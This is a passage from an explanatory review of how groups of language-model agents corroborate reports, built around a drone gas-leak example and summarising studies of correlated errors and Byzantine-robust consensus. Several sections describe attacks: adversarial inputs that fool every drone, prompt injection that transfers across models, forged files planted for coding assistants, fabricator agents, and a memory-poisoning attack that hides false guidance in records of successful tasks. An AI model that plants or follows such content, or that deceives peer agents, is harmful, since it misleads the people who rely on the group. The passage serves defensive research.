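At a threshold of three, false action is five to nine times as common as with independent errors. Other patterns with the same error rate and correlation could produce a false action rate anywhere from 2.7% to 15%. Requiring all five reports hardly helps in the first pattern, but it cuts false action to a fifth in the second pattern. An operator therefore needs to test the whole group on cases where the truth is known and count how often three or more peers are wrong together. Kohli's correlation also comes from a language task, and the correlation in gas detection may be very different.

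Shared errors can also keep agents from acting when they should. If five honest peers each detect 70% of real leaks, the chance that at least three report a given leak is 84% when their errors are independent, but only 78% in the first pattern.

Adding more peers does not solve the problem. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each agent as having a hidden score that determines whether it votes yes or no. If each agent is right with probability p, above one half, and the correlation between their scores is ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches a floor as the group grows:

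$$\varepsilon_\infty = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Across 28 models and four yes-or-no tasks, the average ρ between freely downloadable models from different families was about 0.6. At that ρ, if each agent is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of even an unlimited number of agents will be wrong 14% of the time. With the same 20% error rate, this ρ converts to about 0.37 on the scale of Kohli's correlation, close to Kohli's 0.39.

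Li and Hai also tested how much a better threshold helps. Compared with a simple majority, a threshold based on the costs of false and missed actions reduced the average loss by 13%. Allowing for correlated errors as well brought the reduction to 16%. Most of the reduction therefore came from taking the costs into account, although allowing for correlation changed the best threshold in 41% of cases.

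### One input that produces an instant majority

The steam outside the school was an accident, but an attacker can deliberately cause the same kind of error. Suppose the attacker finds a picture that the drones' model always mistakes for a gas leak, and hangs it on the school fence. The first three drones to pass all report a leak, and the others immediately have the three reports they need. This is one-shot poisoning, and it works even if no drone believes or repeats another's message.

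As with copied reports, the safety condition k ≥ f + 1 gives no protection, because no agent is compromised. A higher threshold only makes the attacker wait for more drones to pass. Average error rates are also a poor guide to this risk, because a model that misjudges 1% of ordinary pictures may misjudge one particular picture every time, and the attacker chooses the picture.

Corroboration between copies of one model still protects against a single hijacked drone that falsely reports a leak, because the other drones see nothing unusual at the school. It fails when the attacker can alter something all the drones look at.

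Running different models makes this attack harder, but a single input can sometimes mislead several of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an analysis of a public competition, reports that one group of nearly identical planted messages worked on nine models from several families. In *NameTrap* (2026), content built to mislead one model also misled a second at least once in 52% to 73% of the pairs tested, depending on the agent software. Distillation, which trains models on a shared teacher's outputs, can make the problem worse. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues found that it made the models' weaknesses overlap more, so fewer distinct inputs were needed to mislead the whole group.

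### How much mixing models helps

Copies of one model add very little to each other's reports. When Li and Hai asked the same model repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers, the median correlation between the hidden scores was 1.00. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from one model. Assigning the copies roles, such as advocate or skeptic, does not reliably fix this. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the correlation between the errors of copies with different roles ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, depending on the roles and the dataset.

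Several different models do better than copies of one model. Chen compared repeated answers from the best model with answers from several models of similar accuracy. The correlation fell from 0.80 with the single model to 0.42 with the mixed group, so three reports were worth about 1.6 independent ones instead of 1.2. With three answers each, the mixed group was also 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average.

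That gain depended on the models being similarly accurate, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one that is right. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a set of 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier one.

Sharing a developer is a poor predictor of which models will err together. Among Kohli's judges, the average error correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

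Even when mixing families lowers the correlation, the number of shared errors may hardly change. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effects of error rates and correlation. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between those errors is ρ, then the chance that both accept a given false claim is

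$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two agents each have a 20% error rate, reducing the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%, so making agents more accurate can help more than making them more diverse.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using 15 freely downloadable models and a simple classifier that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but mixed pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, mixed pairs jointly accepted slightly more false claims than same-family pairs.

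Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing them by family. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models construct their answers to open-ended prompts by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. They then used ten sets of questions to compare the 200 most diverse groups of five models with other groups of similar accuracy. The table gives the results per 100 questions when a group answers only if enough of its members agree.

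| Matching answers required | Group | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Comparison | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| 3 of 5 | Most diverse | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| 4 of 5 | Comparison | 51.8 | 5.7 | 42.5 |
| 4 of 5 | Most diverse | 50.7 | 5.0 | 44.3 |
| 5 of 5 | Comparison | 28.2 | 1.9 | 70.0 |
| 5 of 5 | Most diverse | 28.0 | 1.4 | 70.6 |

With a threshold of three out of five, diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten without reducing the number of correct ones. At the two stricter thresholds, the reductions were too uncertain to establish a benefit. Raising the threshold had a much larger effect than diversity, but it left over 40% of questions unanswered at four out of five and about 70% at five out of five. It would probably help less with yes-or-no claims, since models that get those wrong all give the same wrong answer.

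The best member of the diverse groups, chosen on separate questions, answered 84.7% correctly, which beat both the majority vote and the 78.1% the groups scored when they always gave their most common answer. An operator concerned only with accuracy would use that one model. But a drone that trusts only its best peer has no protection if an attacker hijacks that peer. Requiring corroboration reduces that risk but gives up some accuracy.

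An operator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out false claims from those that both models accepted. Given one false and one true claim, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64% to 66% on new kinds.

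## Tests in which one agent or one message is poisoned

Khan and colleagues did not test whether corroboration stops one-shot poisoning. Other researchers have since tested groups of language-model agents in which one agent lies or believes something false, and the false claim usually spreads. There is less evidence on whether a second source stops it, because none of the tests makes agents wait for a chosen number of reports before acting. The closest are a vote in which two of three separate answers must agree and a benchmark of rules for admitting claims to a shared memory. The other tests provide only indirect evidence about the rule, mostly by showing what happens when agents need only one source.

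### One path to the evidence

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested a chain of three agents on questions about made-up facts in short passages. An attacker tried to mislead a worker, which reported its conclusion to an aggregator. The aggregator then gave the final answer without seeing the passage or the attack.

Wang and Mannby tested two Claude models, two GPT models and one Gemini model as aggregators. The models gave no wrong answers in 780 trials with an honest worker, but were wrong in 94.7% to 98.0% of trials with a corrupted one. When the attacker had fooled the worker, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials.

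Each aggregator had a single report and no other access to the passage, so it had nothing to compare the report with. Its errors therefore don't show that it was gullible. When Wang and Mannby also gave the aggregators the passage, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials, even though the attacker was still fooling the workers.

A corroboration threshold of two would have prevented all the errors, but only because the aggregator would have accepted no reports, including correct ones from honest workers. The rule would help in such a chain only if a second worker read the passage independently, which Wang and Mannby did not test.

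The researchers found a similar weakness in two commercial coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can hand a search to a cheaper model. They planted forged documents in a folder of genuine ones. Each forgery was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5 searched the folder itself and accepted the false answer for 1 of 180 facts. When it had to send the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 to search, it accepted 75 false answers. When it sent another copy of Opus 5, it accepted none. Opus always pointed out the missing reference line when it read the forgery itself, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned it.

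The paper's title slightly overstates the result. Haiku accepted 136 of the 180 false answers when it worked alone, so the combined system was much safer than its weakest member. Even a careful agent, though, needs a detectable flaw to recognize a forged correction. When Wang and Mannby removed both flaws from one kind of forged correction, Opus 5 accepted 175 of 180 false answers on its own.

A threshold of two would have blocked both that forgery and the genuine record, because only one document supported each. An attacker who can write one file can usually write several, so the agent would have to count the original sources of the evidence instead of the files.

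Wang and Mannby tested two kinds of verifier in this file-search setting, with 40 runs each. The system made 15 errors without a verifier, 3 with a verifier that required the searching agent to quote the original record, and 1 with a sceptical verifier that had been told only that the folder might be unreliable.

Forty runs are enough to show that both verifiers helped, since chance would rarely produce drops that large, but too few to show which verifier is better. With 3 errors in 40, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 20%, and with 1 error, anywhere from 0.1% to 13%. Even if the true rates were 7.5% and 2.5%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 300 runs of each. The test shows the value of checking or doubting a source, but it doesn't measure the value of counting sources, because neither verifier supplied a second independent report.

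### How one false premise spreads

A bare assertion from one peer has little effect on the strongest models. In Wang and Mannby's tests of 18 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol never gave up a correct answer because another agent contradicted it, but they always did when they saw a forged document. Some older models were more easily swayed by a peer's assertion than by a forged document. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer 58% of the time after the assertion and 25% of the time after the document.

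Agents that talk to one another and search a shared web encounter both kinds of evidence. Yu and colleagues put one fabricator among five honest agents for ten rounds and tested 540 false claims. The table shows how often some of the models accepted a claim when asked about it alone, and how many honest agents accepted it by the last round.

| Model | Asked alone | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
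| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 95% |

Having more honest agents made little difference. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, one fabricator convinced 84% of five honest agents and 83% of nine.

The fabricator repeated its claim and published a new article every round, so this was not strictly one-shot poisoning. But in tests on two small models, belief in the claim persisted after the fabricator left. By then, honest agents that believed the claim had published articles supporting it, so a newcomer could find several authors who agreed. A rule that counted authors would have treated those articles as corroboration. Honest agents would not have published them under the relaying rule of Malkhi and colleagues, which Yu and colleagues did not test.

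Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed one false statement through groups of cooperating agents. They counted an agent as adopting the statement if its output asserted or depended on it. By the end, 100% of agents had adopted it in groups with a central coordinator, 98% in groups without a centre, and 92% in chains. The lowest figure was 82%, in groups arranged in layers with some sideways links.

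They describe the spread with an equation for the chance that an agent newly adopts the statement in a given round:

$$P(\text{agent } i \text{ adopts}) = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \beta s_j)$$

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. sⱼ is the probability that agent j already holds the false belief, and β is the chance that an agent holding it passes it to agent i in one round. One successful transmission is enough for agent i to adopt the belief, so the equation describes a corroboration threshold of one. The equation fits the observed spread closely, but Xie and colleagues did not compare it with a model in which agents need several sources before adopting the belief.

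Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 in groups without a centre. Under the equation, an agent with one convinced neighbour has a 37% chance of adopting the statement in the next round, and an agent with two has a 60% chance. If the threshold were raised so that two neighbours had to succeed in the same round, these chances would fall to 0% and 14%. A statement planted in one agent could then not spread, but one planted in two agents still could. Preventing adoption matters much more than later self-correction, because the estimated chance of an agent dropping the false belief was at most 2.5% per round.

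The layout of a group also determines whether a second source is available. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) placed one attacker among six agents answering multiple-choice questions and had it defend a wrong answer for ten rounds. The results cover questions that the honest agents all got right without an attacker. When every agent could talk to every other, honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one 33% of the time. In a star-shaped group, where all messages pass through one central agent, the rate was 65% with the attacker at the centre and 24% with the attacker at the edge.

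When the attacker is at the centre of a star, honest agents hear from nobody else, so making them wait for two agreeing reports would stop the attack but also stop them from learning anything from one another. In the fully connected group, each honest agent has four honest peers and could wait for two of them to agree. Similarly, in Abedini and colleagues' mathematical model, if agents give all their peers equal weight, one attacker's influence shrinks towards zero as a fully connected group grows, but an attacker at the centre of a star keeps its influence however many agents join.

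### What a second source changes

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a threshold of two out of three. They gave a false passage to one, two or all three honest agents in a group running on the same model. The questions covered commonsense reasoning, moral judgement and general knowledge. The agents either discussed each question before deciding or answered separately, with the majority answer taken as the group's.

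With one misled agent, discussion was never significantly better than the separate vote. On the moral questions it was worse, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the discussion also ended in a vote. The misled agent could persuade the others during a discussion, but they outvoted it when they voted separately. The separate vote also used at most 4,800 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per question, while the discussion used at least 10,000.

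The advantage usually reversed when two or three agents had read the false passage. Discussion was then up to 24 points more accurate in two of the three models, because agents sometimes persuaded one another to drop the error. We would expect this reversal from the safety condition k ≥ f + 1, since two misled agents are enough to meet a threshold of two, even though neither is lying.

Outvoting a misled agent also depends on the remaining agents being right. Suppose that three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and err independently. The majority is right about 90% of the time, because two correct agents can outvote one that makes a mistake. If one agent is always wrong, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time.

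Unlike in majority corroboration, the agents in this experiment answered from their own knowledge instead of reporting separate observations, and the vote always produced an answer. An agent following majority corroboration could have waited when its peers disagreed. Becker and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results do not show how often it would have waited or how many true claims it would have missed.

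They also added one sentence to the prompt, warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised the accuracy of a group that discussed and then voted by up to 18 points. When the passage was true or absent, the warning did not measurably reduce accuracy. This fits Wang and Mannby's result for the sceptical verifier and suggests that a warning is worth trying where no second source exists. When only one agent was misled, though, the warning helped mainly where the other two were not already outvoting that agent.

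Without a counting rule, the benefit of a second source can depend on who speaks first. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked a leader agent to calculate the pressure loss in a pipe while an adviser argued for a wrong formula. The leader, GPT-4o mini, rejected the formula in only 47% of runs, even though its prompt included a warning about misleading advice. The leader was never misled when they added an honest adviser who spoke before the misleading one, but it was misled in 30% of runs when the honest adviser spoke second.

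Becker and colleagues found that the misled agent had more influence when it spoke last. Honest agents that disagreed with it then adopted its answer 24% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. The two experiments use different models and forms of discussion, so they don't establish a general advantage for either position. They do suggest that a program should count the reports, because the order of arrival doesn't affect a count.

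The pipe test provides little evidence on whether a second adviser helps stronger models, because the lone adviser never misled GPT-4o or o3-mini. GPT-4o still got the calculation right in only 62% of runs, so a model that resists a false report may still not know the right answer.

Adding agents does not help much if they have no evidence of their own. When one key witness lied in the object-location test by Yan and colleagues, about half of the groups' failures ended in a majority for the liar's answer, and the rest ended with no majority. Adding observers who had seen nothing made false majorities less common but did not make correct ones more common.

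### When a false claim returns as team memory

Some groups of agents save records of successful tasks and consult them when a similar task comes up. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, show how a malicious member can exploit these records. The member helps the team answer one question correctly but adds false guidance about a different, later question. Because the team's answer is correct, the system saves the whole conversation as a success. When the later question comes up, the system may show that record to every member.

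Ahn and Chang tested the attack on teams of three agents running on GPT-5.4 nano. For questions the team answered correctly without an attack, the table shows how often the attack made the team give the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

| Type of question | False correction stated directly | Stored record, attacker absent | Stored record, attacker present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 3.6% | 23% | 33% |
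| Common misconceptions | 18% | 60% | 80% |
| Medicine | 12% | 49% | 79% |

Honest agents usually rejected the correction when a teammate stated it directly, but often followed it when it appeared in the stored record of the team's past success. In one medical case, an agent recognised the correct answer, that a drug was unsafe for a patient with heart disease, but still chose the drug named in the stored guidance. Tests on a second model, Gemma 4 31B, show that the change began before any discussion. After reading the stored record, honest agents gave the attacker's answer an average probability of 61%. The average was 3% when the malicious agent stated the same correction with no stored record behind it.

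The teams already decided by strict majority, so two of the three agents had to agree. This gave little protection because all three had read the same record. Two honest agents could agree on the false answer even though only the malicious agent had asserted it. The misleading picture on the school fence also produced an instant majority from one input.

The attack required the attacker to know the later question in advance, and allowed up to three chances to plant the guidance. It was less effective with G-Memory, an existing system that organises past records and shows agents only a selection. It succeeded there on 22% to 40% of questions. On the misconception questions, a record stored in G-Memory with no attacker present misled the team 14% of the time, compared with 25% for a direct statement. Retrieving a claim from memory therefore doesn't always make it more persuasive.

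An auditing agent that read the team's conversations afterwards helped only partly. In the basic memory system, it cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 46% on the misconception questions and from 79% to 67% on the medical ones. Bad medical guidance was harder to catch because the auditor could not check it from the conversation alone.

Agents therefore need corroboration before writing a claim into shared memory as well as before acting on it. Suppose the hijacked drone correctly reports that a bridge is open and adds that there is a gas leak at the school. Other drones cross the bridge safely, and the system saves both statements as part of a successful mission. The crossing confirmed that the bridge was open, but the gas leak still has only one report behind it. If every drone later reads the log and treats the leak as established, a threshold that applies only to new messages won't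 catch the error.

The system should save the leak as team knowledge only after k distinct peers have independently reported it. Until then, it can log the claim as hearsay under the original drone's name, so that others can check a lone witness's warning in case it is true. The claim counts as one report however many drones read it, so sharing it through the log can't create a false majority.

Ahn and Chang did not test such a rule, but *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compares several rules for deciding which claims agents may share through memory, including one that requires a vote among independent sources. That rule kept out word-for-word copies of a false claim but let through some reworded copies.

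## Tests in which attackers confirm one another

Suppose the attacker now controls three drones. Each one reports a gas leak at the school, signs the report with its own key and attaches a reading labeled as coming from its own sensor. Drone 8 requires three reports, so it accepts the claim at once. Counting reports offers no protection once the number of compromised drones reaches the corroboration threshold.

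### How a vote fails

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, tested what happens to a vote when corrupted agents become the majority. They gave groups of five agents problems with definite answers, in mathematics, logic and tracking objects that change places. Between one and four of the agents in each group were corrupted by a private note recommending the same wrong answer. On problems with seven moving objects, groups running on Llama 3.3 70B voted for the right answer 98.4% of the time with one corrupted agent and 93.0% with two. The figure fell to 0.8% with three and zero with four.

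Accuracy fell less for models that often ignored the note. Groups running on Qwen3-30B still got 54.4% of the same problems right with three corrupted agents, and 51.3% when all five had the note. So a corrupted agent in this study has received bad advice, which makes it a weaker threat than an agent that an attacker fully controls.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no cleverer way of counting answers would help. Suppose three of five drones report a leak and two report none. The three may be right and the two compromised, or the two may be right and the three compromised. The votes are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the votes, treats all drones alike and favours neither answer must give the same verdict in both. It therefore can't be right more than half the time in both cases.

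A corroboration threshold favours inaction, because the system does nothing until enough reports arrive. Raising the threshold to four would stop three colluding drones from getting a false leak report accepted, but the two honest drones could then never get a true one accepted.

### Two coordinated agents against one

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found that two compromised agents planting matching false claims did less harm than one working alone. Six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max exchanged answers to 1,317 factual questions for five rounds. With no attack, 1.8% of the agents' claims were false and unsupported. The figure rose to 9.7% with two compromised agents and to 12.8% with one.

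The comparison is uneven because the lone agent planted 2,720 false claims and the pair planted only 2,185. Even per planted claim, though, the lone agent raised the rate by about a tenth more. The paper's tables also give conflicting figures for the group's accuracy under the coordinated attack, 90.3% in one and 81.7% in another, but all of them show the coordinated attack doing less harm than the lone agent.

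A likely reason is that agents in this system did not need several matching reports to accept a claim, so there was no threshold for a second liar to help meet. In Jamshidi's model, an agent takes up a claim from one neighbour at a time, with a probability that depends on the neighbour's confidence, its position in the network and how far the two agents disagree. Coordination should matter most in systems that require several reports, but Jamshidi did not test one.

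### An AI doctor with dishonest advisers

Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025), in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, studied a system that does respond to agreement. A language model played a doctor answering 50 questions about medicines for common illnesses, while four assistants all recommended the same wrong treatment. Most runs used Llama 3.3 70B. A doctor programmed to accept anything that more than three assistants agreed on gave a wrong prescription every time. A doctor told to respect the majority was wrong 98% of the time, as was a doctor given no such instruction.

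The first result follows from the programming, since four assistants are more than three. The last is hard to interpret because Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the reference answer as a successful attack, including a different dose of the right drug, and never tested the doctor without the assistants. In a smaller test, which also covered Grok 4 Fast, the doctor with no instruction failed even against two assistants, while the one told to respect the majority resisted two but gave in to four or six. If persuasion were the main cause, we would expect the doctor told to respect the majority to be easier to mislead, so many of the other doctor's errors may have been ordinary dosing mistakes.

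The doctor that was told to respect the majority provides better evidence. In one published exchange, four assistants recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for high blood pressure. The doctor acknowledged that guidelines mention lisinopril, the correct drug, but took the assistants' agreement as a sign that practice had changed and prescribed hydroxyzine.

Bashir and colleagues then added a verifier, a separate agent that compared the prescription with trusted guidelines and could overrule it. Wrong prescriptions fell to zero, which is unsurprising because the verifier had the reference answers. The test shows that a verifier with an answer key defeats collusion, however many agents collude, but not how well a verifier would do if it had to find and interpret the guidelines itself.

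The verifier also becomes the most valuable target. In Jamshidi's experiment, biasing the verifier towards accepting unsupported claims raised the false share to 16.4%, more than either attack on the agents did. Random verifier errors can also undo the benefit of Jamshidi's own defence, which checks claims, gives less weight to agents that have made false ones, and temporarily excludes the worst offenders. The defence cut the false share from 11.8% to 7.2% when the verifier worked normally, but the share rose to 11.9% when Jamshidi reversed 30% of the verifier's decisions at random.

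### Letting a minority interrupt

Liu and colleagues propose a defence that needs no verifier. The five agents write one answer together, taking turns to add at most 100 tokens, so an honest agent can correct a mistake before the others build on it. The group writes five such answers in parallel and takes the most common result.

With three or four corrupted agents out of five, this method was on average 25.1 percentage points more accurate than voting on separate answers, across five models and six sets of problems. On the seven-object problems, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 89.1% with three corrupted agents, and from 0% to 65.6% with four. Having the agents read one another's finished answers and then revise their own gained only 4.0 points over a vote, apparently because corrections came too late, after each agent had committed to a complete answer.

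To see why taking turns worked, Liu and colleagues stopped 160 of these joint answers after each turn and measured how strongly an uncorrupted copy of the model favoured the right answer over the planted one. In full cycles of five turns, each honest turn raised the log-odds of the right answer by 0.352 on average, and each corrupted turn lowered them by 0.047. Two honest turns therefore outweighed three corrupted ones:

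$$2 \times 0.352 - 3 \times 0.047 \approx 0.56$$

The corrupted turns did little damage because those agents followed a fixed note and did not try to rebut the corrections. If each turn had done five times as much damage, the gain would have disappeared. An attacker who answered every correction with a plausible wrong calculation might well do that much damage, but Liu and colleagues tested only fixed notes.

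Sharing the reasoning also gives a single corrupted agent more influence than voting does. When corrupted agents were in the minority, the two methods were equally accurate on average, but not for every model. With two corrupted agents, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answered 81.2% of one set of algebra problems correctly by voting and 64.1% by writing together. An operator who expects few compromised agents could lose accuracy by switching from voting to writing together.

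### Following the most confident agent

Another approach keeps the vote but gives more weight to agents that are surer of their answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, designed a method of this kind:

1. Each agent answers the question and gets a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. It compares its score with its neighbours' scores and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident.
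3. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

The simpler way to get the score is to prompt the model for its confidence. The other is to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier trained on right and wrong answers.

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in which six were "malicious". With the classifier, the group chose the right answer to all ten mathematics questions and all ten safety questions in every network layout they tried. With stated confidence, it was right on 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

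However, the malicious agents were weaker models answering as well as they could, not trying to mislead anyone. Zheng and colleagues had picked questions that separate strong models from weak ones. In the mathematics test with stated confidence, the honest agent ran on GPT-4o mini and the six malicious agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 59% and 70% of the agents' first answers were right, so the malicious agents must have been right at least half the time. The experiment shows that confidence can help a group find its most competent member, but an attacker can claim to be certain of a wrong answer.

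*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the method against attackers that confirmed one another. Four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol worked on math competition problems alongside three attackers that gave wrong answers and reported a confidence of 1.0. Before the agents exchanged messages, each honest agent solved every problem. After the confidence-weighted vote, the majority of the honest agents had the right answer to only 10% of the problems.

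### Scoring the neighbours' answers

Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders say about their confidence. Each agent judges the answers for itself:

1. It answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores each answer it receives in the same way.
3. Among the neighbours whose answers score lower than its own, it discards the lowest-scoring ones, up to a limit F, the assumed maximum number of unreliable neighbours.
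4. It reconsiders its own answer in the light of the answers that remain, and then repeats the process from the second step.

The network must also have enough links that discarding F neighbours doesn't cut honest agents off from one another. Lee and colleagues require it to be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Among seven agents, F can be at most three, because if they are split into groups of three and four, no agent can have more than four neighbours outside its own group.

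The table gives results for fully connected groups of seven after six rounds. The first group had three attackers, and each of the others had one attacker and two weaker honest agents. The last two columns show how often the majority of honest agents ended with the right answer.

| Problems | Strong agents | One strong agent before talking | Confidence-weighted vote | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
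| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | 4 × GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 4 × Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 0% | 77% |
| Commonsense questions | 4 × GPT-5 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 4 × Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47% | 75% |

Self-Anchored Consensus did far better than the confidence-weighted vote in every row, but it improved much less on what a strong agent could do alone. In the first row, the honest agents would have scored 100% if they had ignored their peers, and the discussion lowered their score by seven points. Weaker agents benefited most clearly. On MATH-500, the two weak agents in the fully connected group rose from 42% to 55%. The method also requires many more model calls than a simple vote. With seven agents and six rounds, it makes 91 calls per question, compared with seven for the vote.

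The filter depends on how well each agent scores answers. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent with a wrong answer may give correct neighbours low scores, discard their answers and stay wrong. The filter ensures that a reliable agent keeps no answer scoring worse than the worst answer from another reliable agent, but the scores are the agent's own opinions. The attackers in these tests replayed wrong answers from a weak model and did not write answers designed to earn high scores, which would be the natural next attack.

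### The one-third bound

Zheng and colleagues describe six malicious agents out of seven as far beyond the limit in classical theory, which requires fewer than a third of the agents to be compromised. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state the limit precisely. Suppose every agent can message every other, messages arrive reliably and all agents act in step. A method that guarantees exact agreement among the honest agents exists if and only if

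$$N \ge 3B + 1$$

where N is the number of agents and B the number of compromised ones.

A group of three drones shows why one compromised member in three is too many. Drone 1 has to tell drones 2 and 3 whether to meet in the north or the south. Drone 3 hears "south" from drone 1, but drone 2 says that drone 1 told it "north". Either drone 1 gave two different orders or drone 2 is lying about the one it received, and drone 3 can't tell which. If drone 2 is the liar, drone 3 must follow drone 1 and go south. But if drone 1 is the liar, drone 2 is honest and in the same position, so by the same reasoning it goes north, and the two honest drones end up in different places. With a fourth drone, the honest ones could compare three accounts of the order and settle on the most common. (Signed orders would also expose drone 1, because drone 2 could show drone 3 the order it received.)

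Neither meeting place is correct in itself, so the drones can rely only on messages. But an agent can check arithmetic for itself. If six agents say that 17 × 23 is 401, the seventh can do the multiplication and get 391, even if none of its peers are honest. So on tasks with answers that an agent can check, a method can cope with more than a third of its agents being compromised without contradicting the theorem.

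The tests also measured whether the group chose the right answer, not whether its agents agreed. In one of Zheng and colleagues' networks, a star with a malicious agent at the centre, the classifier version always chose the right answer for the group, but only two of the seven agents held that answer at the end. The group therefore failed by the classical standard. The theorem also guarantees success against the worst possible attacker, and a weaker model doing its best is much less dangerous than that. Majority corroboration does not aim at agreement either, so the bound does not limit it.

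Language-model agents do badly when the value they must agree on is arbitrary. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. Even with no attackers, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. When no agents were malicious, warning them that some might be reduced the success rate of the larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding between one and four attackers to eight honest agents reduced success further, mainly because the groups ran out of time; they rarely settled on an invalid number.

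Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on a small Llama model. Agreement is possible under the bound with up to seven attackers, but with six, the honest agents did not agree in any of the 30 runs. The theorem establishes only that some method would work, and asking a language model to move towards the others evidently does not work.

Anand and Pappas then added a classical filter. Before each agent chose its next number, ordinary software sorted the numbers the agent had received and removed the B lowest and the B highest. Agreement rose to nearly 100%. It stayed there even with more than seven attackers, because these attackers always proposed numbers near the ends of the range, which the filter removed. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could get past the filter by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

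For yes-or-no hazard reports, this filter becomes the corroboration rule. If a report of a leak counts as 1 and no report counts as 0, removing the f highest and f lowest values can leave a 1 only if at least f + 1 peers sent one. The filter therefore adds no protection beyond that rule, and it also fails when f + 1 attackers agree.

### Claims that an agent cannot check

The defences that withstood a corrupted majority all had some way of recognising a right answer besides counting the agents who gave it. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a check that accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 9, so passing it multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 9. Adding colluding agents cannot change that ratio, because the check's result doesn't depend on how many agents sent the claim.

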